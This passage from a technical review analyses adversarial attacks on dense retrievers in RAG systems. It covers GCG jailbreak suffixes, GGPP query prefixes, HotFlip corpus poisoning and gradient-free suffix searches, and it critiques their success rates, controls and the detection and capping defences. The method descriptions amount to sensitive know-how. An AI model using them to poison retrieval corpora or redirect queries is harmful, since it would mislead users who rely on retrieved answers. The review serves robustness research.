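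The best-known later variant is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* to make chat models answer requests they had been trained to refuse. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, chooses one position and tests replacements only there. GCG shortlists replacements at every position, tests a random sample of them and keeps the best. This change raised the success rate on one of the paper's tests from 25% to 88%.

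Su and colleagues made a similar change for retrieval. Their method tries the top few candidates at every position, then the next few if none helps. Its shortlist contained the best candidate more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 13% for HotFlip's shortlist at a single random position.

A search method can outperform HotFlip without using a gradient. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) compared 14 search methods using equal compute. HotFlip came last, and a method that replaced the gradient with random numbers roughly matched GCG.

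### A prefix that redirects the query

Gradient Guided Prompt Perturbation (GGPP), from Hu and colleagues, applies this kind of search to the query. It puts a few tokens in front of the user's question so that a chosen wrong passage enters the top k and the correct passage drops out.

Let $\mathbf{u}$ be the vector of the question with its prefix, $\mathbf{w}$ the vector of the wrong passage and $\mathbf{r}$ the vector of the right one. For one of the four embedding models, the search minimises

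$$\mathcal{L}=1-\cos(\mathbf{w},\mathbf{u})+\lambda\cos(\mathbf{r},\mathbf{u})$$

The loss falls as the query moves towards the wrong passage and away from the right one, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of moving away. With $\lambda=1$ and vectors of length one, minimising this loss is the same as maximising the wrong passage's lead over the right one, as in the two-passage example earlier. For the other three models, Hu and colleagues use the mean squared difference $D$ between vectors:

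$$\mathcal{L}=\sigma\big(D(\mathbf{w},\mathbf{u})\big)+\lambda\Big(1-\sigma\big(D(\mathbf{r},\mathbf{u})\big)\Big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Both losses depend on only two passages, but the wrong passage also has to outrank most of the others in the collection. The search therefore also checks the actual ranking and stops when the wrong passage is in the top k and the right one isn't.

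Hu and colleagues report that a search from arbitrary tokens mostly fails, so they choose the starting prefix by masking each token of the wrong passage in turn and measuring how far the passage's vector moves. The tokens whose masking moves it most become the prefix. The search then follows GCG. It uses the gradient to shortlist replacements, tries random combinations from the shortlists and keeps any that lower the loss. Hu and colleagues assume access to the embedding model and the two passages, but not to the whole collection.

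Hu and colleagues tested four embedding models on four collections, covering film professionals (from IMDB), basketball players, books and Nobel winners. They took the first 1,000 entries of each source and used templates to write a question and a passage for each. They kept only the questions for which a model originally retrieved the correct passage in its top ten, because ordinary search failures could otherwise have counted as successful attacks.

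The table gives the percentage of remaining questions for which the wrong passage ranked first, then the percentage for which it ranked in the top ten. The prefix had ten tokens for SFR-Embedding-Mistral and five for the other models.

| Collection | GPT-J-6B | Mistral-7B | Qwen-7B | SFR-Embedding-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 68.4 / 88.6 | 30.6 / 41.6 | 29.8 / 45.7 | 22.5 / 22.5 |
| Basketball players | 31.3 / 59.6 | 11.3 / 29.6 | 25.5 / 52.6 | 28.5 / 28.9 |
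| Books | 43.3 / 63.8 | 38.1 / 58.8 | 25.3 / 61.8 | 18.7 / 19.8 |
| Nobel winners | 60.2 / 77.9 | 28.8 / 50.0 | 29.6 / 65.0 | 71.6 / 71.6 |

The description of these rates covers only the wrong passage's position. The search's stopping rule also requires the right passage to drop out, but the results don't include a separate rate for that. This matters because a language model that receives both passages can still find the answer.

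The rates probably underestimate what the attack can do. In an appendix, Hu and colleagues varied $\lambda$ for Mistral-7B on IMDB. Lowering it from the default of 1 to 0.5 raised the success rate for reaching first place from 30.6% to 40.1%, and for reaching the top ten from 41.6% to 51.5%.

### Is the prefix still a perturbation?

Because the prefix starts from words of the wrong passage, it can change the meaning of the query. In one published example, the question is why the chemist Richard R. Ernst won a Nobel prize. The prefix is mainly the full name of another chemistry laureate, who is the subject of the wrong passage. A passage about either person is a reasonable result for a query that names both. In two of the book examples, the prefix also contains words from the target's title, but a prefix from the IMDB set has no obvious connection with its target.

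A person reading the Nobel question could still tell which laureate it was about, so the right answer arguably hasn't changed. But the failure is weaker evidence of fragility than one caused by a meaningless prefix would be. It suggests these models give too much weight to a stray name, which may be a fault but is not very surprising.

Three controls would help explain the success rates: a random prefix of the same length, the starting prefix before any optimisation, and the name of the wrong passage's subject. Neither the main results nor the appendices report an attack success rate for any of them. Without the rate for the starting prefix, readers cannot tell how much the gradient search added to the effect of the words copied from the target.

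On Mistral-7B and IMDB, GGPP moved the wrong passage into first place for 30.6% of questions, compared with 2.0% for an adapted version of GCG and 0.8% for Universal Adversarial Triggers, an older attack based on HotFlip. Since GGPP uses GCG's search step, most of its advantage over GCG probably comes from the starting words or the loss. The adapted GCG pulled the query towards the wrong passage but, as described, didn't push it away from the right one. Hu and colleagues tested the starting words separately on only one query, where they made the search converge faster.

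The embedding models are another weakness. GPT-J-6B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B are general language models that were not trained for retrieval, and Hu and colleagues averaged their last-layer vectors to get embeddings. Even before the attack, GPT-J-6B placed the correct IMDB passage in its top ten for only 51.5% of questions, although there were just 1,000 passages and each question contained the person's name. The figure was 75.5% for Qwen-7B, 81.6% for Mistral-7B and 100% for SFR-Embedding-Mistral, which was trained for retrieval. The worse a model did before the attack, the higher the attack's top-ten success rate on IMDB.

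GPT-J-6B's vulnerability seems more likely to come from its poor retrieval than from its size. Questions that only just pass the filter probably have small score gaps between the right passage and other passages, so a small movement of the query is enough to change the result. Hu and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to GPT-J-6B having the fewest parameters, but it has almost as many as the other two general models.

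SFR-Embedding-Mistral is the most relevant test for real systems. The attack's success rate against it was between 18.7% and 28.9% on three collections but 71.6% on Nobel winners, where the model had retrieved every correct passage before the attack. Good ordinary retrieval therefore doesn't rule out a high attack success rate. The top-one and top-ten rates were also almost identical, so the attack nearly always either put the wrong passage first or failed to get it into the top ten. Hu and colleagues suspect that the model's sensitivity to context is responsible. It's also possible that a prefix either names the target clearly enough to make it the best match or has little effect.

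The small collections also limit what we can conclude from the rates. Passages written from one template share most of their wording, so they differ mainly in names and dates. A prefix that contains another person's name may therefore be unusually effective. In a collection of millions of passages, the wrong passage would also have to outrank many more passages.

### Detecting the prefix

Hu and colleagues trained two classifiers to recognise the altered queries from the embedding model's internal activity. ACT, which needs less computation, is a logistic regression on the last layer's activations. SATe uses the attention weights, which measure how strongly each token draws on the others. Each experiment used 100 queries with GGPP prefixes and 100 with control prefixes, split 60% for training and 40% for testing.

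ACT separated attacked queries from control queries with an AUROC of 86.4% to 100%, depending on the model and collection. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attacked query a higher score than a randomly chosen control query, so guessing would give 50%. SATe scored between 91.3% and 100% but took 58.5 milliseconds per query on Mistral-7B, compared with 2.4 milliseconds for ACT.

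The controls make this an easy test. Hu and colleagues built them from important words in the correct passage, whereas GGPP prefixes start from words in a different passage. A detector could therefore do well by checking whether the prefix matches the question. The controls include no greetings, typos or other ordinary additions, so the false-alarm rate on real traffic is unknown.

Half the test queries were also attacks, which would be unusual in practice. For Mistral-7B on IMDB, ACT found 96.2% of the attacks and 97.6% of its alarms were correct, which implies false alarms on about 2.4% of the control queries. If one query in 1,000 were an attack and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, only 4% of the alarms would be correct. The detector might still be useful for triggering a second search, but blocking every flagged query would mostly affect innocent users.

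### Poisoning the document collection

GGPP needs control over the user's question. Corpus poisoning adds passages to the collection instead, which is a more plausible attack on a system that searches public web pages or a wiki. One added passage can also affect many users.

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) developed a version of this attack in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*. They start with a set of training queries $Q$ and look for the passage $a$ with the highest average similarity to them:

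$$\max_a\ \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}E_Q(q)^\top E_P(a)$$

One passage can't be close to every kind of question, so the attack first uses k-means clustering to sort the queries into groups with similar vectors. It then runs a separate search for each group to produce one passage, so making 50 passages takes 50 groups and 50 searches.

Each search starts from a random passage in the collection, cut to 50 tokens. At every step, the program picks a token at random, uses the gradient to shortlist 100 replacements, measures their actual effect on a batch of 64 queries and keeps the best. Over 5,000 steps, it tests up to 500,000 replacements. The finished passages are mostly jumbled words, though some fit the group's subject, such as basketball terms for questions about basketball.

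Zhong and colleagues then added the passages to the full collection and tested them on queries not used in the search. An attack succeeded if at least one added passage appeared in the top 20. The table gives success rates in per cent for 1, 10 and 50 added passages. The NQ collection has about 2.7 million passages, and the MS MARCO collection, which uses real web-search queries, has 8.8 million.

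| Collection and added passages | Contriever | Contriever-ms | ANCE | DPR, trained on several datasets | DPR, trained on NQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ, 1 | 84.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NQ, 10 | 98.1 | 52.5 | 14.7 | 10.6 | 3.8 |
| NQ, 50 | 99.4 | 80.9 | 34.3 | 28.3 | 18.8 |
| MS MARCO, 1 | 75.2 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| MS MARCO, 10 | 92.2 | 20.9 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| MS MARCO, 50 | 98.6 | 34.9 | 11.6 | 16.3 | 13.9 |

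A single adversarial passage among 2.7 million ranked in Contriever's top 20 results for 84.2% of unseen NQ questions. The other retrievers, which were trained on labelled question-passage pairs, were much harder to attack. With 500 added passages, less than 0.02% of the NQ collection, the success rate was at least 50% for every retriever.

The passages written for Contriever with NQ questions also ranked highly for questions on other subjects. When Zhong and colleagues added 50 of them to a collection of financial documents, at least one reached the top 20 for 94.1% of the questions. The figure was 76.1% for scientific papers and 69.6% for a collection of arguments. The attack must therefore have found more than words shared by the training and test questions.

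### Long vectors and lost slots

Part of the explanation is the length of the passages' vectors. Contriever ranks passages by the dot product, which is

$$E_Q(q)^\top E_P(p)=|E_Q(q)|\,|E_P(p)|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. A passage vector that is twice as long needs only half the cosine to get the same score. Zhong and colleagues found that their passages had unusually long vectors, so these passages could score well on many questions without being close in direction to any of them.

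In a test on Contriever, capping the length of every passage vector at 1.75 cut the attack's success rate from 99.4% to 0.6%, while ordinary top-20 accuracy fell only from 56.7% to 53.4%. (The published formula for the cap inverts the ratio, so it would lengthen long vectors instead of shortening them.) These adversarial passages therefore depended heavily on vector length, but the experiment doesn't appear to include a new search for passages that could beat the capped retriever. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) later found that a stronger attack also works on retrievers that ignore vector length, and that Contriever is unusually vulnerable.

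Attack success means less in this experiment than in GGPP, because an added passage only has to take one of 20 places and the correct passage may still occupy another. A success rate of 99.4% doesn't mean that 99.4% of users lost the passage they needed. The jumbled text is also unlikely to persuade a reader of anything. When Zhong and colleagues made each passage begin with a fixed false message, success on Contriever fell from 84.2% to 11.7% with one passage and from 98.1% to 59.6% with ten. The jumbled text is also easy to detect, since the probabilities GPT-2 assigned to its words separated the added passages from Wikipedia almost perfectly.

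The attack had no effect on BM25, where passages written for Contriever never reached the top 20. Zhong and colleagues also searched for passages that would work against BM25 itself, but the results, such as the word "what" repeated 50 times, failed too. Common words like "what" add little to a BM25 score, however often a passage repeats them. This is good evidence that one passage can't rank highly for many different keyword searches, but weaker evidence about a passage aimed at a single known question, because that passage could include the question's rare words.

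Transfer between dense retrievers was almost as poor. Passages written for Contriever succeeded on fewer than 0.5% of queries with Contriever-ms, its close relative, and no passages worked across different families of models. The high success rates thus apply to an attacker who has the retriever's weights. They show that harmful passages exist for each retriever, but an attacker without the weights might not be able to find them.

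### How stable are the results?

*Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) repeated Zhong and colleagues' experiments and introduced a faster version of the attack, which cut the time to generate one passage from four hours to 15 minutes. It confirmed that transfer between retrievers is close to zero. It also found that when the attacker has no sample of user queries, success depends on how many passages the attacker adds.

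Success rates can also vary widely between runs of the same attack. Su and colleagues ran HotFlip four times against Contriever-ms on MS MARCO and got an average success rate of 22.7%, with a standard deviation of 12.0 percentage points. The attack starts from a random passage and chooses positions at random at each step, and a small gain in similarity can lift a passage over the cut-off for many questions at once. A single run is therefore a poor measure of how vulnerable a retriever is.

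The search may also optimise a passage that the retriever never receives. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* points out that Zhong and colleagues' method works on tokens, whereas a real attacker can only add text. Converting the chosen tokens to text and tokenising that text again can produce different tokens, which makes the passage less effective. Published success rates may therefore be too high, even when the search has missed better passages.

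The size of the collection has an even larger effect, so success rates from collections of different sizes can't be compared directly. Su and colleagues report that one HotFlip passage succeeded on 65.7% of NQ questions with ANCE, compared with 1.0% in Zhong and colleagues' experiment. For Contriever-ms, the figures were 58.4% and 0.5%. Su and colleagues measured success on a random sample of 10,000 passages instead of the full 2.7 million. A passage in 20th place in such a sample would be in roughly 5,000th place in the full collection, far below any normal cut-off. A stronger attack is unlikely to explain the difference, because Su and colleagues used shorter passages and fewer search steps.

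In their own set-up, Su and colleagues also measured how much the gradient contributes. They compared HotFlip with a search that chose candidate swaps at random, and with their own method, AGGD, which uses the gradient at every position. The table gives the percentage success rates on NQ with one added passage, averaged over four runs.

| Retriever | Random candidates | HotFlip | AGGD |
|---|---|---|---|
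| Contriever | 80.2 | 91.1 | 92.5 |
| Contriever-ms | 32.5 | 58.4 | 63.5 |
| ANCE | 31.0 | 65.7 | 80.9 |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 3.7 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| DPR, trained on NQ | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

Using the gradient more than doubled the success rate on ANCE but made little difference on Contriever, where random candidates already did very well, or on DPR, where every method mostly failed. The random version is also optimised, because it tests candidates and keeps those that help. Much of the damage to Contriever therefore comes from repeated testing and selection. Anyone who can query the retriever thousands of times could do this without a gradient.

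## How much more damage do optimised perturbations do than random ones?

Su and colleagues' random search keeps the best of 150 candidates at each step, so it is already a form of optimisation. To measure what optimisation adds, a tester also needs changes made with little or no selection. Wang and Yu's *DeRAG* experiments include such a control, comparing random additions to a query with GGPP and with a gradient-free search.

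### Random and optimised suffixes

Wang and Yu sampled 100 queries and 1,000 documents from each of four collections: SciFact (scientific claims), FiQA (financial questions), FEVER (claims to check against Wikipedia) and MS MARCO. For each query they chose an irrelevant document as the target and tried to raise its rank by appending up to five tokens to the query. The table gives the percentage of queries for which the target ranked first, then the percentage for which it reached the top ten.

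| Collection | Random suffix | GGPP | Evolutionary search, five tokens | Evolutionary search, shortest suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 0.0 / 11.5 | 14.6 / 45.8 | 10.4 / 46.9 | 19.8 / 57.3 |
| FiQA | 1.1 / 12.2 | 10.5 / 48.0 | 6.3 / 42.9 | 12.6 / 52.0 |
| FEVER | 1.0 / 15.2 | 12.2 / 54.5 | 12.2 / 51.5 | 18.5 / 51.5 |
| MS MARCO | 34.0 / 76.0 | 83.0 / 100 | 66.0 / 97.0 | 57.0 / 100 |

On the first three collections, GGPP got the target into the top ten about four times as often as random suffixes did. The gap on SciFact is 34 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. GGPP put the target first for 10% to 15% of queries on these collections, while random suffixes almost never did.

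MS MARCO looks different because random suffixes already reached the top ten for 76% of queries, so even a perfect score for GGPP would be only 1.3 times as high. Wang and Yu suggest that the MS MARCO documents are few and repetitive, but all four samples had 1,000 documents, so of these two explanations only repetition could account for the difference.

### Weak points in the comparison

The retriever is the original BERT, not trained for retrieval. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that such models are easier to attack, so a model trained for retrieval might resist both kinds of suffix better. It's hard to predict how the ratio between the damage they do would change.

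Random search also had far fewer tries. In the published table, it averages 20 to 44 iterations, depending on the collection, while the evolutionary searches average 361 to 3,403. On SciFact, random search succeeded for 11.5% of queries in an average of 32 iterations. If each iteration tested one suffix and every suffix had the same chance of success on every query, that chance would be about 0.4%. At that rate, 1,256 tries (the average for the five-token evolutionary search) would succeed for 99% of queries. The real figure would be lower, because some queries are much harder to redirect than others, but random search with an equal budget might still close much of the gap. Wang and Yu don't explain what counts as one iteration of random search, and they give no count for GGPP, so the published figures aren't enough to correct for the difference in tries.

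Some success rates are lower for the top 20 than for the top ten, which is impossible within a single run because any document in the top ten is also in the top 20. GGPP's rate on FEVER falls from 54.5% to 40.8%, and the random rate on MS MARCO falls from 76% to 71%. Each cut-off probably had a separate run, since the evolutionary search targets a particular cut-off and stops once it gets there. The SciFact percentages support this, because the top-ten rates fit a total of 96 queries and the top-20 rates fit a total of 92, so the two sets of results don't cover quite the same queries. If so, GGPP did 14 points worse at an easier task on FEVER, which gives some idea of how much these rates can vary from run to run.

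Results for the evolutionary search also vary. In a later experiment, Wang and Yu ran it on both prefixes and suffixes, with first place as the goal. Suffixes succeeded for 31 of 100 FiQA queries, more than twice the rate in the main comparison. Prefixes also succeeded for 31, but only 17 queries were in both groups, so at least one method worked for 45. Testing only suffixes would have missed 14 of these. A wider search might raise GGPP's rates in the same way.

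### Searching without gradients

The evolutionary search did about as well as GGPP although it never computes a gradient. It starts with a set of random suffixes and repeats these steps:

1. For each suffix in the set, pick three others at random. Represent their tokens as embeddings, and add a fraction of the difference between two of them to the third.
2. Replace each resulting vector with the nearest real token.
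3. Mix the new tokens with those of the original suffix.
4. Keep whichever of the two suffixes has the lower loss.

For a query $q$, a suffix $s$ and a target document $t$, the loss is

$$L(s)=\max\{0,\ \tau_k-\text{sim}(q+s,\,t)\}$$

where $\tau_k$ is the similarity of the document in place $k$. The loss is zero once the target is in the top k. One version of the search always uses five tokens. The other starts with one and adds another only when it stops making progress, so its suffixes averaged between 1.3 and 2.8 tokens.

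For the top ten, the differences between GGPP and the two evolutionary searches are all small enough to be due to chance. GGPP clearly led only for first place on MS MARCO, with 83% against 66% and 57%. Wang and Yu call their attack black-box, but it needs similarity scores for hundreds or thousands of trial queries. A search service that shows users only a ranked list wouldn't supply those scores.

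The choice of objective mattered more than the use of gradients. In another test, Wang and Yu took documents ranked 100th and tried to move them to first place with five tokens. They ran the evolutionary search once with a ranking-based loss and once with the target's similarity to the query as the only goal.

| Collection | First place, ranking loss | First place, similarity only |
|---|---|---|
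| FEVER | 26% | 1% |
| FiQA | 23% | 2% |
| MS MARCO | 29% | 7% |
| SciFact | 31% | 2% |

The similarity search raised the target's similarity by 0.04 to 0.07 on average. But a suffix that moves the query closer to the target can also move it closer to many other documents, which then still rank above the target. With the ranking loss, the target climbed 76 to 88 places even though its average similarity fell on three of the four collections. An optimised attack with a poorly chosen objective can therefore look almost as harmless as a random one.

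Wang and Yu also attacked BM25, which gives gradient methods no gradient to use because its score comes from counting words. The evolutionary search with the shortest suffixes put the target in the top ten for 81% to 99% of queries. This isn't surprising, since one rare word from the target document can raise its score a lot. They ran no random control, but most random words don't occur in a given document and would add nothing to its score, so optimised suffixes probably do much better than random ones against BM25.

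### What the gradient contributes

Attacks on the document collection allow a cleaner test of how much the gradient helps. Su and colleagues compared HotFlip with a random search that differs from it only in how it chooses candidates. The random search needed 900 candidates per step to match HotFlip with 30.

Su and colleagues conclude that the random search is 30 times slower. This figure leaves out the compute needed for the gradient, but computing one gradient takes only about as much compute as testing a few candidates, so the saving is still large. The gradient therefore helps mainly by reducing the compute needed for the search.

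With equal numbers of candidates, the measured advantage of the gradient depends heavily on the cut-off. These are the success rates for one planted passage against the retriever ANCE on Natural Questions, in per cent:

| Passage must reach | Random candidates | HotFlip | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 1.9 | 8.7 | 4.6 |
| Top 5 | 10.1 | 31.4 | 3.1 |
| Top 10 | 18.8 | 47.6 | 2.5 |
| Top 20 | 31.0 | 65.7 | 2.1 |
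| Top 100 | 71.6 | 94.9 | 1.3 |

The planted passages are the same in every row, but HotFlip looks nearly five times as effective as random candidates at one cut-off and only a third more effective at another. A single multiplier for the harm done by optimisation is therefore meaningless without the cut-off and the size of the collection. The collection here was a sample of 10,000 passages.

The gap can also widen when the passages are tested on questions about new subjects. On the kind of questions used in the search, random candidates did almost as well as HotFlip against Contriever, with top-20 success rates of 80.2% and 91.1%. When Su and colleagues tested the same passages on the FiQA collection, the rates were 41.1% for random candidates and 69.7% for HotFlip. Choosing candidates by gradient seems to have produced passages that this retriever ranks highly for a wider range of questions,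 a difference that was mostly hidden in the easier test.

A gap of ten points can also come from chance. In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, five runs of the faster attack on Contriever, with one passage each, had an average success rate of 73.1% and a standard deviation of 19.9 points. In the same study, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas reran Zhong and colleagues' code and found that one passage succeeded on 48.4% of questions with Contriever-ms on the full collection. Zhong and colleagues' original 2023 paper reports 0.5%, which Li and colleagues suspect is a misprint. If they are right, the size of the collection explains much less of the gap between 0.5% and Su and colleagues' 58.4% than it seemed to.

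*The Silent Saboteur* (2025) presents another attack that doesn't need gradients. This black-box attack, ReGENT, replaces words in a document and was significantly more effective than HotFlip. However, researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with, and this applies to Wang and Yu's results too.

### Black-box and white-box edits in GraphRAG

*GraphRAG-LTM* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) seems to show a larger benefit from gradients. The study attacked a form of RAG that also uses a graph of facts. The system extracts short facts from the documents in advance, such as "Harwick ferry, started in, 1890", and links those that share a person, place or thing. For each question, the retriever finds ten passages, and the system follows the links from them to find more evidence.

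Both query attacks replace up to five words or tokens to push the originally retrieved passages down the ranking. The black-box attack tries synonyms and checks how the ranking changes, while the white-box attack uses the retriever's gradients to choose replacements. An edited question must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the original, measured with a separate embedding model.

Tang and colleagues tested three question sets with three retrievers and two language models. White-box edits lowered answer F1 more than black-box edits in all 18 combinations. With Llama 3 8B, the margin ranged from 1.3 points for the retriever mxbai on the MuSiQue questions to 11.4 for Contriever on HotpotQA, though the largest margin may be slightly higher in another setting. The table shows averages over the nine combinations for each language model. Retrieval F1 measures how well the final evidence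 matches the sentences that support the right answer.

| Language model | Measure | Original | Black-box edits | White-box edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Answer F1 | 30.8 | 19.8 | 14.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | Retrieval F1 | 36.6 | 33.2 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | Answer F1 | 36.4 | 19.7 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | Retrieval F1 | 37.7 | 33.7 | 33.7 |

White-box edits thus reduce answer quality by about five points more than black-box edits on average, a loss 1.3 to 1.5 times as large. But the black-box attack can use only synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary of related words, while the white-box attack can use any token in the vocabulary. An attack with more options should do more damage even if it is no better at choosing among them. To isolate the effect of the gradient, Tang and colleagues would have had to give both attacks the same candidates.

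Average retrieval F1 was almost identical under the two attacks, which is another reason to doubt Tang and colleagues' conclusion that gradient access strengthens the attack on the ranking. With mxbai on HotpotQA, black-box edits harmed retrieval slightly more. The extra loss in answer quality must therefore come largely from something retrieval F1 doesn't measure. If the language model also receives the edited question, an arbitrary token may confuse it more than a synonym would. Some edits may also change the right answer, since a similarity of 0.8 doesn't guarantee that the question keeps its meaning.

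The white-box attack could probably be stronger, because at each step it tests only the gradient's first choice instead of a shortlist.

The study compares random and targeted changes to the graph, but it does not include random edits to queries. With Llama 3 8B and the retriever BGE on HotpotQA, deleting 5% of the facts at random lowered answer F1 from 55.8 to 55.3. Deletions that first targeted facts connecting separate documents lowered it to 52.8. The targeted deletions did about six times as much damage as the random ones, although the loss was only three points. They followed a simple rule and used no search or gradient.

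### Random noise in place of an attack

Optimised attacks can take so much computation that researchers use random changes instead. In *Deep Learning Based Dense Retrieval*, Zhong, Wu and Honda (2024) planned to compare five retrievers using the 2023 corpus-poisoning method (whose first author is a different Zhong). Generating the passages required too much computing power, so they added random noise to the queries instead.

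BERT-style models store each token as its position in a vocabulary list. The noise program selects each token with a fixed probability and adds a random whole number from 0 to 9 to its position, which usually turns it into an unrelated token. In a query about cheeseburgers, for example, "double" became "assembly" and "cheese" became "sometime". The table shows the effect on nDCG@10, averaged over FiQA, HotpotQA and Quora (a set of paired questions).

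| Retriever | Original score | Loss at 5% noise | Loss at 20% noise | Share lost at 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | 0.73 | 0.027 | 0.144 | 20% |
| BERT | 0.74 | 0.039 | 0.174 | 24% |
| Contriever | 0.70 | 0.028 | 0.135 | 19% |
| DPR | 0.51 | 0.052 | 0.209 | 41% |
| SimCSE | 0.35 | 0.028 | 0.129 | 37% |

SimCSE lost the fewest points at 20% noise, but those points were more than a third of its score. Zhong, Wu and Honda recognise that its accuracy was already low without noise.

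These figures are a reasonable estimate of average-case robustness to garbled queries. They also prove that harmful changes exist, because every query that fails under noise is an example of one. But they don't measure how much more damage a chosen change would do, because the program never checks the ranking or keeps the most harmful result. The noise also isn't a good model of typos, although Zhong, Wu and Honda describe it as one. It can replace "cheese" with "sometime", which a person misspelling "cheese" wouldn't type.

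A more basic problem with using the noise as a substitute for poisoning is that it changes the query and leaves the collection alone. Contriever was vulnerable to poisoning mainly because it gave high scores to passages with unusually long vectors. Changing the query can't expose this weakness if the collection contains no such passages. The experiment therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that ANCE's training makes it resilient to adversarial attack.

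The cost was a real obstacle in 2024. At four hours per passage, making ten passages for each of five retrievers on three datasets would have taken 600 hours on one graphics processor. With the faster version from the 2025 reproduction, it would take less than 40. The speed-up relies on a simple property of the dot product. The average similarity of a passage $a$ to a batch of queries equals its similarity to the average query vector:

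$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}E_Q(q)^\top E_P(a)=\Big(\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}E_Q(q)\Big)^{\!\top}E_P(a)$$

The program can compute the average vector in advance and then deal with one query vector instead of a whole batch.

Other gradient-based attacks are still slow. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026), which studies documents with planted instructions, reports that three such attacks took about 18, 28 and 40 minutes per query on an H100, a powerful graphics processor. Running all three on the full set of 1,294 queries, with two retrievers and two positions for the planted text, would have taken about ten months on one H100. The researchers tested 200 queries instead. This sample gives a margin of error of up to seven percentage points, but the results still describe the attacks they meant to measure.

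## Do scores on ordinary perturbations predict vulnerability to attack?

Random changes to queries can't measure how much harm an attack would do, but they might still show which retrievers an attack would harm most. That would be useful, because a typo test takes little computing, while a poisoning attack on several retrievers can take days. The evidence partly supports using random changes to rank retrievers roughly by vulnerability. It doesn't support the much stronger claim that they predict how often an attack on a given retriever would succeed.

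### Two tests of the same eight retrievers

A study published in April 2026 tested eight dense retrievers on both ordinary perturbations and attacks. Contriever and BGE-M3 are small BERT-type models. The other six are based on large language models and have 4 to 8 billion parameters. Of these, Qwen3, Linq and GTE are general-purpose retrievers, while ReasonIR, DIVER and ReasonEmbed specialise in queries that require reasoning. The study used the version of Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO, which earlier poisoning studies call Contriever-ms.

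The query test uses the five variations from Penha, Câmara and Hauff: misspellings, reordered words, synonyms, paraphrases and keyword style. A misspelt query has exactly one altered keyword. The test covers NQ, MS MARCO, HotpotQA and FiQA, and the score is the percentage of nDCG@10 that a retriever loses.

The poisoning test used the faster attack from *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, with full access to each retriever's weights. The researchers added 10 or 50 passages of 50 tokens each to the full NQ, MS MARCO and HotpotQA collections. As before, an attack succeeded if at least one added passage reached the top 20 for a query not used in the search. Both tests used five random seeds.

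The table shows the drop caused by misspellings on MS MARCO and the attack success rates with 50 added passages, all in per cent. The misspelling figures are approximate.

| Retriever | Misspelling drop, MS MARCO | Attack success, MS MARCO | Attack success, NQ | Attack success, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 42 | 89.3 | 94.8 | 99.5 |
| ReasonEmbed | 27 | 10.1 | 11.9 | 24.1 |
| DIVER | 27 | 8.4 | 20.7 | 13.5 |
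| BGE-M3 | 17 | 6.1 | 21.2 | 55.0 |
| Linq | 6 to 12 | 0.7 | 14.8 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3 | 6 to 12 | 0.3 | 5.2 | 11.0 |
| GTE | 6 to 12 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The attack also rarely succeeded against ReasonIR, with success rates of 0.1% on MS MARCO, 3.8% on NQ and 0.7% on HotpotQA. The 0% success rate against GTE might rise with a longer search, since *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) attributes its own low success rates to short searches and reports that stronger models needed more steps.

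On MS MARCO, Contriever did worst of the seven retrievers on both the misspelling test and the attack test, followed by ReasonEmbed and DIVER, then BGE-M3, then the three general-purpose models. If the two tests were unrelated, the groups would fall in the same order only about once in 420 times. But misspelling on MS MARCO is only one of 15 combinations of query variation and question set that have a matching attack result, and the match is weaker for other combinations.

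Linq is the clearest exception. Its drop from misspellings on MS MARCO was among the smallest, yet the attack succeeded on 43.8% of HotpotQA queries, a higher rate than for DIVER or ReasonEmbed. Part of this mismatch comes from comparing two question sets, because the attack on Linq succeeded on only 0.7% of MS MARCO queries. Across all eight retrievers, the rank correlation between attack success rates is 0.93 for NQ and HotpotQA but 0.81 for MS MARCO and HotpotQA, so a typo test on MS MARCO can't reasonably be expected to predict attack success on HotpotQA much better than that.

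### Other variations give other rankings

Testing only word order would have missed Contriever's vulnerability to attack. Swapping two words lowered its score on NQ by only about 3%, less than for several of the larger models, but the poisoning attack succeeded on 94.8% of NQ queries. Removing common words to imitate keyword searches changed the sensitivity ranking again. BGE-M3 was the most sensitive retriever on NQ and HotpotQA, with drops of about 20.5% and 16%, and did worse than Contriever on both.

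Replacing one word with a synonym lowered every model's scores. On MS MARCO, the retrievers lost between 22% and 27% of their scores, while the success rates of attacks on them ranged from 0% to 89.3%. GTE resisted poisoning and was the most stable retriever overall across the five variations, but synonyms still lowered its scores. Some of the loss may come from poor replacements. In one of the study's examples, "come out" becomes "arriving out" in a question about a phone's release date.

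*Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?* (2021), an earlier comparison of older ranking models, also found that which models were most robust depended on the test. Pre-trained models performed most evenly across individual queries, but the paper singles out DSSM, Duet and Conv-KNRM, which predate that kind of pre-training, as robust to attacks on the query.

### Drops don't convert into attack success rates

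Even when misspellings and attacks rank the models in the same order, how much a model's score drops under misspellings is a poor predictor of how strongly an attack affects it. Contriever's drop on MS MARCO was about 1.6 times as large as ReasonEmbed's, but its attack success rate was almost nine times as high.

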